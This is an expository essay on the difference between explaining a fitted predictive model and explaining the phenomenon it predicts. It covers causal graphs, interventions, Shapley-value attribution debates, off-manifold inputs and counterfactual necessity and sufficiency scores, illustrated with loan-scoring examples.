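# Explaining a Predictive Model and Explaining What It Predicts

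## One causal graph for the world, another for the model

A predictive model is a rule for guessing something unknown from things already known. A bank uses one to guess how well an applicant will repay a loan, and a hospital might use one to guess from an X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. To build such a rule, someone collects past cases whose outcomes are now known, picks a family of functions (straight lines, say, or neural networks) and has a computer search that family for the function whose guesses come closest to the recorded outcomes. This search is called training, or fitting. Afterward the parameters stay fixed, and the result is a *fitted model*, a function f that turns inputs into a prediction. An *input* is a variable whose value someone actually feeds to f. The *phenomenon* is the process in the world that produces the outcome, which for the bank means people earning, saving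 and repaying loans.

People have different reasons for asking why a model made a prediction. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, while a biologist who has fitted a model to gene data may hope to learn some biology from it. An answer can be about the model or about the phenomenon it predicts, and the two are easy to confuse because a sentence like "savings matter for repayment" can describe either. Training rewards only accuracy, which is one reason to treat explaining and predicting as separate aims, as the statistician Galit Shmueli does. It is harder to settle whether an answer about the model can ever also be an answer about the phenomenon, and this depends a good deal on which causal graph the person answering has in mind.

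### The outcome and the prediction

The outcome, Y, is what the borrower does over the life of the loan. The prediction, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), is the number the bank's function returns when the bank runs it. The two have different causes. An applicant who overstates her savings on the form changes Ŷ but not Y. If she loses her job a month after the bank has scored her, Y changes, but Ŷ has already been computed. A model is accurate if Ŷ is usually close to Y in cases like those it was trained on, which can be true even when Ŷ and Y have quite different causes.

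Notation often hides the difference between an outcome and a model's prediction of it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write Y for the output of the algorithm and warn in a footnote that it is "not a property of the external world". Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, use one letter for both a patient's symptom and the model's prediction of that symptom, but draw a different graph for each.

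### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the modeller left out. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, reads the equals sign in such an equation as an assignment that computes the variable on the left from the values on the right. Brulé (2018), in *Causal programming*, shows why the direction matters using Newton's second law, which we can write algebraically as F = ma, m = F/a or a = F/m. Only a = F/m, read as an assignment, fits what happens when someone pushes an object harder, because the object accelerates more while its mass stays the same.

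The causal graph of a model has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph is acyclic if no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

An *intervention*, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. X no longer depends on its usual causes, but whatever depends on X still does. Brulé's example is smoking and cancer. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also, separately, more likely to get cancer. The gene is then unusually common among smokers, so their cancer rate mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the gene. Under do(smoking), everyone smokes regardless of their genes, so the two effects are no longer mixed.

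If the researcher has measured the gene, she can work out the result of the intervention without performing it. She takes the cancer rate among smokers within each genetic group and averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is smoking, y is cancer and z runs over the versions of the gene. If she has not measured the gene, she cannot use the formula, and no amount of data on smoking and cancer alone will let her work out how much of the association comes from smoking. The gene is then a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved common cause of two observed variables. Graphs mark a hidden confounder with a *bidirected edge*, a double-headed arrow (↔) between the two variables it affects. Two variables can have both an ordinary arrow and a bidirected edge between them, as smoking and cancer probably would.

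### Markovian and semi-Markovian

An acyclic causal model whose noise terms are independent of one another is *Markovian*. This independence means that the modeller has left out no common cause, so the graph needs no bidirected edges. The smoking example is Markovian when the model includes the gene. If the modeller leaves the gene out, its influence moves into the noise terms for smoking and cancer, which are then correlated. Brulé calls such a model *semi-Markovian*, as do Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *PC-Fairness*.

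Other authors use "semi-Markovian" differently, which can cause confusion. Rahman and Coon (2026), in *Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction*, use a convention they take from Pearl's textbook, in which every acyclic model is semi-Markovian and those with independent noise are also Markovian. They prove that their model is semi-Markovian just by checking that its graph has no cycles, and then show that it is also Markovian in a special case. Under Brulé's usage, a model cannot be both. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013) reserves the word for models in which each hidden variable has no causes and exactly two observed effects. *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2013) applies it to models that may contain cycles.

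So the sentence "the predictions come from a semi-Markovian model" can mean that hidden confounding is present, or only that nothing in the model causes itself. Here we use "semi-Markovian" in Brulé's sense, to mean that the model is acyclic and some of its noise terms are dependent.

### Income, savings and a loan

A small invented example shows how far apart the two graphs can be. Let A be a person's income, B their savings and Y a score for how well they repay. All three are deviations from the average, in units that give income and savings a variance of 1. The world works like this:

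- A = U_A, where U_A has variance 1
- B = 0.8A + U_B, where U_B has variance 0.36
- Y = A + U_Y

The U terms are independent noise with mean zero. The 0.36 makes the variance of savings 1, since 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. Income causes both savings and repayment, so the graph is B ← A → Y. It has no arrow from savings to repayment because people in this world pay their instalments out of their wages.

The bank has records of savings and repayment but none of income, and it fits a straight line by least squares. As Pearl notes, the slope of that line is the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input. The covariance of B and Y is the average of (0.8A + U_B)(A + U_Y). Every product involving a noise term averages to zero, which leaves 0.8 times the variance of A, or 0.8. Dividing by the variance of savings, which is 1, changes nothing, so the fitted model is

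Ŷ = 0.8B.

There is nothing wrong with this model as a predictor. No other straight line through savings does better on applicants from this population.

Suppose an aunt pays one unit into an applicant's savings account. The prediction goes up by 0.8, but repayment doesn't change, because B isn't in the equation for Y. Suppose instead that the applicant gets a pay rise of one unit. Savings go up by 0.8, so the prediction goes up by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Repayment goes up by 1.

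| Intervention | Change in prediction Ŷ | Change in repayment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raise savings by 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Raise income by 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

(These are average changes, taken over the noise.)

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls an applicant's response to the bank's rule gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, as in the first row, and improvement if it changes the outcome for the better, as in the second. These definitions need a causal model that contains both Y and Ŷ. If the graph had only Ŷ, both rows would show a higher score, and we couldn't tell gaming from improvement. Gaming wouldn't appear in a graph with only Y, because the outcome in the first row doesn't change.

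The second row makes the model awkward to explain. Income is not an input, and the bank has never recorded it, yet a pay rise reliably changes the prediction. Someone who thinks that only inputs can explain a prediction will name savings and report 0.8. Someone who also counts the causes of inputs will add income, at 0.64. Both calculations are correct, but neither number is the effect of that variable on repayment.

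Hidden confounding can also affect the graph of the world without affecting the graph of the model. The bank's records lack income, which is a common cause of savings and repayment, so the graph of the world over those two variables is B ↔ Y. The graph of the model is B → Ŷ. Income produced the correlation between savings and repayment in the training data, but it does not confound savings with the prediction, because savings is the only input to f.

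Predictions are *causally self-contained* when no hidden confounder links them to the variables used to explain them. The bank's predictions are causally self-contained when explained by savings, but may not be when explained by other variables. Suppose an outside auditor, whose data include neither income nor savings, doesn't know that the model uses savings and tries to explain its scores by whether applicants own a car. If richer people are more likely to own cars, then income affects both car ownership and, through savings, the score. The auditor will find that car owners score higher, but the correct edge between car ownership and the score is bidirected, and giving an applicant a car would not change the score.

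*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) addresses the auditor's problem for image classifiers. The inputs are pixels, but people want explanations in terms of *high-level features*, which are properties they can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. Each of these features depends on many pixels. The paper's graphs allow both ordinary arrows from a feature to the classifier's output, Ŷ, and bidirected edges between the two. They exclude in advance any arrow from Ŷ to a feature, because the output cannot change the picture.

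### Joining the two graphs

The loan example adds one node to a graph of the world. *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) describes the general construction. It starts with the causal graph of the phenomenon, including Y, and adds a node Ŷ with an arrow from every input of the trained model. The rest of the graph stays the same. If the model is linear, each new arrow carries the model's coefficient for that input.

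In the combined graph, an effect of Y can be a cause of Ŷ. A model can use any input correlated with Y, whether it comes before or after Y in the causal order, and the effects of Y are often among its best predictors. In Chen and Bhatia's medical example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. Changing the prescription has no effect on the symptom in the ordinary graph of the illness, but it can change the predicted symptom because the prescription is an input. Anyone who reads the ordinary graph as a graph of the predictions will get this wrong. Blöbaum and Shimizu point out the extreme case, in which none of the variables causes Y. Interventions on the inputs can then change Ŷ by any amount without changing Y.

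Wu and colleagues, who study fairness, instead keep the causal model of the population and replace the equation for Y with the predictor. This works when nothing else in the model depends on the decision. If one of the inputs is an effect of Y, the replacement fails because that input and the prediction would then depend on each other. Adding a separate node for the prediction avoids this problem and keeps Y available for comparison.

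Blöbaum and Shimizu wanted the combined graph in order to find out how far to move a feature to get a chosen prediction. A real change to one feature affects others, so they call it naive to hold the other inputs fixed and solve the model's equation for the feature of interest. For example, raising the dose of a medicine may also raise the patient's heart rate and blood pressure. If the classifier takes those as inputs too, its output will differ from the prediction the equation was solved for.

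They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated linear worlds, generally with 70 variables each. In each world, they trained a logistic regression to classify whether a randomly chosen target was above its median, then intervened on the variable with the greatest causal effect on the prediction. With naive interventions, only about 68% of new cases ended up in the intended class, even when they calculated the intervention to produce a very confident classification. When they first traced the change through the causal graph, the share kept rising as they aimed for higher confidence.

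They also tried the method on a well-known dataset of 398 cars (six of which they dropped for missing values), with fuel consumption as the target. It recommended eight cylinders for a predicted 15 miles per gallon, six for 21 and four for 30. The naive calculation recommended impossible numbers of cylinders, some of them negative. Nobody tested the recommendations on real cars, and an algorithm had inferred the causal graph from the same data, so this example illustrates the method more than it tests it. The simulations carry more weight. They are good evidence that the effect of a real-world change on a prediction depends on the causal structure of the world as well as on the model's coefficients, but they measured success in changing Ŷ, so they don't show that the same intervention would change Y.

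Researchers differ on what an explanation of Ŷ has to include. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as the causes of the output, and hold that causal relations among the real features outside the computer are irrelevant. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation meant to guide action also needs a causal model of the world, because acting on one feature may change another. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application, since some uses require faithfulness to the model and others faithfulness to the data. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model can help people understand the phenomenon itself, even if they cannot follow the model's inner workings, as long as there is good enough evidence connecting the two.

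## The view that a model's inputs are all that explains its predictions

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between a true feature of a person or object, X̃, and the value entered into the algorithm, X. In a loan application, for example, X̃ is the applicant's actual savings and X is the number the bank's model receives. Ordinarily X is set equal to X̃, but changing X doesn't change X̃, since a clerk can type any number into the savings field without affecting the account.

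Their graph has three layers. The true features are at the top, connected by whatever causal relations hold in the world. Each true feature has an arrow to its own input, and each input has an arrow to Ŷ. Nothing else has an arrow to Ŷ, because f takes no other arguments. Anyone who knows all the inputs can therefore work out how changing some of them affects Ŷ without knowing the causal relations in the top layer.

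### Setting some inputs and leaving the rest

Suppose someone sets a group of inputs, T, to the values x_T. The average prediction follows in four steps:

1. The intervention replaces X = X̃ with X = x for every input in T.
2. The true features stay the same, because no arrow leads from an input back to a true feature.
3. The inputs outside T still copy their true features, so they keep their usual joint distribution, correlations included.
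4. The prediction is f applied to the chosen values and the remaining inputs, so its average is

E[Ŷ | do(x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is a *marginal expectation*. We can estimate it by taking a sample of past cases, replacing the inputs in T with x_T in each, running the model and averaging the results. The same calculation applies whether income causes savings, savings cause income or something else causes both. The formula is the same as the one for smoking and cancer, with the other inputs in place of the gene, except that the other inputs are always recorded because f cannot run without them.

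The alternative is a *conditional expectation*, E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T], which averages only over cases that had the values x_T. People with large savings tend to have high incomes, so this average also reflects how the model uses income. It is a sensible estimate of Ŷ for someone who has seen only part of the form, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the savings field.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

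The choice between these two averages matters most for *Shapley values*, a popular way to divide a prediction among features. The calculation starts from the average prediction and adds the features of one case in some order, noting how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. At each step, the features not yet added have to be averaged out. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the software package SHAP, defined this averaging with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the definition itself should use marginal expectations instead.

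Their example has two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, with both values equally likely. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. Take a case where both features are 1:

| Features added so far | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional expectations, learning that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, so the expected prediction rises from 1/2 to 1. x2 therefore contributes 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 1/4, the same as x1. With marginal expectations, x1 still varies as usual when x2 is set to 1, so the expected prediction stays at 1/2. x2 then gets 0 and x1 gets 1/2.

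A standard argument for Shapley values is that they give nothing to a participant who contributes nothing. That guarantee still holds here, but it applies to the numbers in the table, not to f. Under conditional expectations those numbers depend on x2, so x2 can receive credit even if f does not depend on it.

The loan example gives a milder case if the bank starts recording income and refits its model. Income accounts for everything that savings had been predicting, so least squares gives Ŷ = A, with a coefficient of zero on savings. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional Shapley values for a linear model with two inputs of variance 1. The Shapley value of an unused input is half the correlation between the two inputs, times the other input's coefficient, times the unused input's value. For an applicant whose savings are one unit above average,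 savings therefore has a Shapley value of 0.8/2 × 1 × 1 = 0.4, even though the bank could delete that field without changing any score.

Rozenfeld also explains where the credit comes from. With two features, the conditional Shapley value averages the results from two causal graphs, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. In effect, the method treats each correlation as causation in both directions.

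The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement) and had coefficients of zero for the other seven, yet all seven still received nonzero conditional Shapley values. An auditor checking that a lender's model ignores a forbidden attribute could wrongly conclude from such values that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with applying the conditional method directly to the training data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique to that patient, the first feature in any order is enough to identify the patient, so all features get the same Shapley value.

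The experiments by Janzing and colleagues support marginal expectations less than their argument does. They used linear models and defined the correct attribution for an input as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal expectations did better by this standard in simulations with three and ten features and on smartphone motion data. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals that attribution, apart from sampling error. Someone who prefers conditional expectations would reject both the standard and the result.

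### Predictive graphs

Chen and Bhatia build the view into their definition of a *predictive graph*, an acyclic graph over some features and a prediction, with ordinary and bidirected edges. The only edge it allows between a feature and the prediction is an arrow from the feature to the prediction. They argue that changing a model's output never alters its inputs, so the definition excludes arrows from the prediction to a feature. It also excludes hidden confounders of a feature and the prediction, since they hold that only the inputs can influence the prediction.

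This view does not restrict the edges between features. Suppose the bank's model takes savings and rent, which both depend on unrecorded income. The graph has savings ↔ rent and an arrow from each to Ŷ. The causal model as a whole is semi-Markovian, but the predictions are causally self-contained, because once savings and rent are known, income gives no further information about the score. Therefore P(ŷ | do(x)) = P(ŷ | x) when x lists all the inputs. Hidden confounding in real data is a problem for this view only if a hidden variable affects Ŷ other than through the inputs.

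Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, make the same allowance for images. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because the same scene produced them, but they don't cause each other. Painting over part of a picture would leave the pixels next to it unchanged.

Some features, unlike pixels, affect each other. Chen and Bhatia don't separate a true feature from its input, so their graphs can also have arrows between features. For instance, a patient's disease affects the prescription, so if a model uses both, a change in the disease affects the prediction both directly and through the prescription. Chen and Bhatia call a feature a *direct cause* if setting it changes the prediction while interventions hold every other feature fixed, which leaves out the effect through the prescription. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural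 Networks* (2023) criticises earlier explanation methods for this omission. If disease and prescription also had a hidden common cause, records alone might not be enough to work out the indirect effect. A predictive graph guarantees only the last step, from the inputs to Ŷ.

Chen and Bhatia prove that the direct causes can be identified from records, without interventions, provided every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. A feature is then a direct cause exactly when the prediction still depends on it given all the others. The example with two equal features breaks this condition because the records contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they can't be used to tell f = x1 from f = x2. Someone with *query access*, the ability to feed a model chosen inputs and read its outputs, can find out by entering (1, 0).

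Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, give a current statement of the view. They treat the inputs as causes that have no causes of their own and the fixed, trained model as the entire causal system. Because anyone can run the model on any input, they don't need to infer unknown counterfactuals and only have to estimate averages from a finite sample. Their method looks for a region of inputs and a range of outputs such that inputs inside the region give outputs in the range and inputs outside it don't. It scores each pair by multiplying the rates at which these two conditions hold. Of the 18 methods compared, theirs scored highest on each of four datasets, from 0.750 on German credit records to 0.988 on mushrooms. A high score means that the region describes the classifier well, so a classifier that was badly wrong about mushrooms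 could have a region that scored just as high.

*FADO* (2026) makes the same point about the work of Janzing and colleagues. It says that their work concerns the predictor's input model and offers no way to recover the world's causal edges from f. For the bank's original model, the marginal expectation would rise by 0.8 for each unit added to the savings field, whether or not savings affected repayment.

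### Inputs that never occur

Marginal expectations combine the chosen values with other people's data, and some of the combinations are absurd. Rozenfeld notes that if a model uses age and possession of a driving licence, the average will include licensed drivers under 16. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no such cases, so the result depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

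Hooker and Mentch studied a common test of feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the predictions get worse. They simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients. When all the features were independent, the test ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the test still ranked the features correctly for a linear model, but for random forests and neural networks it ranked the correlated pair above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient.

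A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x1, which was closely correlated with x2. Where there was data, the forest's predictions depended little on x2. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree reused its prediction from one of the two populated corners, so the forest's output there varied with x2. Shuffling moves many cases into these empty corners.

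The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston housing data, where the average home value is about 22.5. The model explained about 92% of the variance in held-out cases. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the tax rate, and the model predicted −1000 for one of the mixtures used to calculate that figure. In the shuffling test, the importance of a zoning variable fell from about 220 to 0.72 when they kept the shuffled cases close to realistic ones. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected.

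*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. If an explanation method blacks out pixels to see which ones matter, its explanation of a real dog photograph can mostly reflect this quirk. The paper also cites Slack and colleagues, who changed a model's explanations by training versions that differed from the original only on unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes that explanations should use only realistic inputs, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) argues that predictions on inputs absent from the training data don't indicate how a model behaves. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured conditional expectations in risk management for a similar reason.

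Rozenfeld replies that these are practical problems, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and that they don't undermine the causal argument. That seems right, within limits. Hooker and Mentch judge the shuffling test by the equation that generated the data, so they show that the test can mislead people about the phenomenon. The test still describes the forest accurately, because the forest does depend on x2 in the empty corners. Such inputs also occur in practice. An applicant who lies about her savings, or a faulty sensor, makes X differ from X̃, and the model may then receive a combination that no accurate record contains.

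In some cases, though, the model makes no prediction. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a loan model in which nobody with good credit can fail a check, and the model has no value for that combination. The formula for marginal expectations needs f to return a value for every mixture, so ordinary SHAP values are undefined for both of the paper's example applicants.

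*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the intervention but averages only over results in a plausible region. In the example with two equal features, this again gives the unused feature credit. If x2 is set to 1 and x1 varies, the result is (0, 1) or (1, 1). Only (1, 1) is plausible, so the restricted average is 1 and the unused feature gets 1/4, as before. The functions f = x1 and f = x2 differ only on impossible inputs, so anyone who wants to know which feature the model uses has to evaluate it on those inputs. But someone interested only in ordinary cases has good reason to distrust results from such inputs when features are strongly correlated.

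### Fixed and retrained models

Income is not an input to the bank's first model, but it helped produce the coefficient of 0.8. If income had instead raised savings by 0.5 per unit, with the noise adjusted to keep the variance of savings at 1, the fitted model would have been Ŷ = 0.5B. Income may therefore seem to be a hidden common cause of savings and the score.

A confounder has to vary from case to case and affect both the input and the prediction. The incomes of past borrowers set the coefficient once, and it is now the same 0.8 for every applicant, so those incomes are not a confounder as long as the model stays fixed.

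Suppose instead that the bank retrains its model every year and an analyst pools the scores from many years. A recession lowers savings in one year and also changes the training records that determine that year's coefficient. The recession is then a common cause of savings and the score, because it also affects the score through the coefficient. In a graph that omits the coefficient, this common cause appears as a bidirected edge between savings and Ŷ, so the predictions are no longer causally self-contained. The analyst can make them self-contained again by examining each year's model separately or by treating the coefficient as another input.

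Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, distinguishes why a model gave this output for this input from why training produced this function and not another. The answer to the second question lies in the training data and the fitting procedure. Buijsman's example is facial recognition that was less accurate for people with darker skin. The cause was a shortage of such faces in the training data, and adding more of them reduced the gap. Changing the inputs to the finished system would not have revealed this cause.

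Methods that measure importance by retraining also measure something different from methods that query a fixed model. Sundararajan and Najmi list versions of the Shapley value that refit the model on different subsets of the features. Hooker and Mentch recommend procedures of this kind, such as removing a feature and refitting, partly because they avoid unrealistic inputs. If two features, x1 and x2, are equal and the original model uses only x1, a new model fitted without x1 can use x2 and lose no accuracy. x1 would then appear dispensable, although the original model depends on it entirely. This result is useful to someone deciding which data to collect, but it doesn't explain any of the original model's predictions.

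### Predictions that return as inputs

Chen and Bhatia's rule that a prediction never changes the inputs holds for a single prediction, because the inputs come first, but it can fail when predictions are repeated over time. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of her score. She borrows from a more expensive lender, spends her savings on the interest, and applies to the bank again a year later. The first score has affected an input to the second. A graph with one node for savings and one for the score would need arrows in both directions.

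Chattopadhyay and colleagues address a version of this problem in recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and may take each output as the next input. They warn that a causal model with cycles may not determine a unique probability distribution. They therefore unfold the network over time, with separate nodes for the input and output at each step. This makes the graph acyclic, because an output can affect only later inputs.

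Unfolding also shows which inputs an explanation needs to include. A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, so an early input can affect a later output through the memory as well as through the outputs that the network feeds back. If an analyst explains the second output by the second input alone, the first input may be a hidden common cause of both, a problem the analyst can remove by including the earlier inputs.

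The bank's loop is harder to analyze because part of it lies outside the model. At each application, the score still depends only on the form, and a predictive graph describes that step correctly. But the effect of this year's savings entry on next year's score passes through another lender and a household budget. The second step in the derivation of the marginal expectation fails because there is now a path from an input to a later true feature. Calculating the effect would require a causal model of what borrowers do after a refusal.

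### Whether a function has causes at all

All of this treats f as a mechanism that inputs can act on. Buijsman objects that a machine learning model is an abstract object, like a theorem. A program is a specification that many computers can carry out, and researchers who explain a model want to understand the function it approximates, whatever the hardware. On this view, electrical events on a chip cause one another, but it is strictly wrong to speak of causes in the model itself. Others see no difficulty in treating the model as causal. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say a neural network is trivially a structural causal model in which each layer depends on the one before, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) has a section titled "the compute graph is the causal graph".

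Buijsman's alternative keeps nearly everything that the causal view needs. Outputs still depend on inputs, in that a different input would have given a different output. The philosopher James Woodward lists conditions for a proper intervention on a variable, among them that it must override the variable's usual causes and affect the outcome only through that variable. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from these conditions and finds that changing a model's input can meet all of them.

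The equation Ŷ = 0.8B doesn't by itself establish that savings explain the score rather than the reverse, because either can be calculated from the other, just as F = ma can be solved for any of its terms. Some philosophers hope to establish the direction of explanation from the fact that many inputs could produce the same output, so a change in output doesn't determine a change in input. But Buijsman points out that software for advising rejected applicants does pick out a single input, the nearest one that would give the desired result. Buijsman instead appeals to the order of execution. Any computer running the model must have the input before it can compute the output, and overwriting the output during a run doesn't change the input.

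This answer takes its causal direction from the physical computer, where Janzing and colleagues originally placed the causal claim. When a bank's computer returns a score on a particular day, that event has causes even if the function doesn't. The two accounts could disagree about a computer with a bug or a hardware fault, because its output has causes that f leaves out. On a working machine, both give 0.8 as the effect of the savings field on the score.

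## The view that the causes of the inputs belong in the explanation

An applicant's savings depend on what she earned and what she started with, so the causal history of a score computed from them began long before she filled in the form. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. If he was right, an explanation of the score that stops at the inputs is incomplete. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) build their definition of explanation on Lewis's idea in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, and Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) named the software in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* LEWIS after him.

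Janzing and colleagues could accept all of this history, since their graph includes the true features. But they ask about the effect of changing an input, while the researchers in this section ask about the effect of changing a true feature. Two people could therefore agree on every arrow in the graph and still report different effects for income.

### A loan that depends on income twice

Beckers imagines a bank that grants a loan when

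income + 5 × savings > 225,000.

In this example, savings are 0.3 × income plus the applicant's initial deposit, and people with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box at the bank. The outcome Y is the bank's decision, and a model is fitted to records of past applicants to predict it.

Everyone in those records who had a box also got a loan, so the model could learn that people with boxes get loans. The rule is correct for all past applicants, but it is useless as advice because renting a box doesn't change income or savings. If the model uses the box, renting one would change the prediction Ŷ but not the actual outcome Y. Savings of 45,001, however, guarantee the loan at any income.

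Advice can also be causally correct and still do harm. An applicant has an income of 50,000, an initial deposit of 25,000 and savings of 40,000. Her savings bring her total to 250,000, so she qualifies. The bank tells her that her income and initial deposit are enough. She concludes that she doesn't need such large savings and spends 20,000. Her total falls to 150,000, and the bank turns her down. The bank hadn't told her that its statement was true only as long as she left her savings alone.

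Beckers calls the applicant's income and deposit *weakly sufficient* for the loan, because they secure it if the other variables respond in their usual way. Savings of 45,001 are *directly sufficient*, because they secure it whatever happens to the other variables. He proposes a more general notion, *strong sufficiency*, in which the explanation also lists the variables that nobody may interfere with. The applicant would then learn that her income and deposit are enough as long as she doesn't touch her savings.

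Rejected applicants face the same ambiguity. Suppose a model adds an applicant's income to five times her savings and accepts her if the total exceeds 225,000. With an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, her total is 200,000. If her savings stay fixed, she needs an income of just over 100,000. But each extra unit of income normally adds 0.3 to savings, and therefore 2.5 to the total, so an income of just over 85,000 is enough if she goes on saving as before instead of spending the extra money.

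Beckers also wants to cover cases in which no single change would have reversed the decision. An applicant with an income of 250,000 and an initial deposit of 50,000 would have got the loan even with no income. Her income was also enough by itself, but an income of 200,000 would not have been. Beckers therefore counts her earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 as an *actual cause* of the loan. This is useful to know if she is thinking of taking a job at the lower salary and spending her savings.

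Many methods for advising applicants assume that no input causes another. Beckers proves that weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent under this assumption. If income and the deposit had no effect on savings, fixing them would leave savings free to take any value, and a guarantee would have to hold for every value. The different kinds of counterfactual explanation also become equivalent, so both answers to the rejected applicant would be 100,000. Direct causes, actual causes and the parts of a good sufficient explanation become equivalent too. An adviser who makes this assumption cannot express the warning the first applicant needed.

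### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Beckers assumes a deterministic world and perfect knowledge of it, but Galhotra and colleagues work with probabilities. They compare a value x of an attribute X with a lower value x′, among people who share some characteristics k. Ŷ = 1 means approval, Ŷ = 0 means rejection, and Ŷ_x is the decision a person would get if X were x.

- The *necessity score*, P(Ŷ_x′ = 0 | X = x, Ŷ = 1, k), is the probability that an approved person with the higher value would have been rejected with the lower one.
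- The *sufficiency score*, P(Ŷ_x = 1 | X = x′, Ŷ = 0, k), is the probability that a rejected person with the lower value would have been approved with the higher one.
- The *necessity and sufficiency score*, P(Ŷ_x = 1, Ŷ_x′ = 0 | k), is the probability that a person would be approved with the higher value and rejected with the lower one.

The characteristics k can describe one person or a subgroup, or be left out to cover everyone. In one example, Maeve, a rejected applicant, would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the loan for furniture. Irrfan, an approved applicant, would have had a 53% chance of rejection with a worse credit history.

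An attribute's necessity and sufficiency scores can differ a lot. In German credit data, credit history and checking account status had sufficiency scores near 1 but low necessity scores. Improving either would reverse most rejections, but worsening one would seldom reverse an approval, because approved applicants usually have other things in their favour. In a dataset of adult incomes, age had a high necessity score and a low sufficiency score. Galhotra and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset records household income for married people, and growing older doesn't make a person married.

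The scores concern what would have happened, so an analyst can't calculate them from the records of decisions alone. With a complete structural causal model, she could work out which noise terms fit a person's record, replace the equation for X and recompute the decision. Galhotra and colleagues consider this impractical and require only the causal diagram, the graph without the equations. The diagram shows which variables to adjust for, such as the gene in the smoking example. After adjusting for them, the analyst can estimate how many people would be approved if they all had the value x.

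This still gives only a range for each score unless the algorithm is *monotone*, meaning that raising X from x′ to x never turns an approval into a rejection. Suppose the bank approves 40% of applicants with low savings and would approve 70% of the same people if their savings were high. If the algorithm is monotone, those 40% stay approved, so the extra 30 points come from the 60% who were rejected, and the sufficiency score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Without monotonicity, all of the rejected 60% might gain approval while three-quarters of the approved 40% lost it, which would also leave 70% approved. The score could therefore be anything from 0.5 to 1.

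Galhotra and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating data in which age had a non-monotone effect. Their scores stayed within 5% of the true scores as long as fewer than a quarter of the people approved at the lower age would have been rejected at the higher age.

An attribute can have a high score even if the algorithm never receives it. Galhotra and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online shop that set its prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. This worked against people with low incomes, who tended to live farther away. Income was not an input, but distance was a *proxy* for it. An auditor who looks only at the inputs would miss the influence of income, but LEWIS can measure it if the diagram has an arrow from income to distance.

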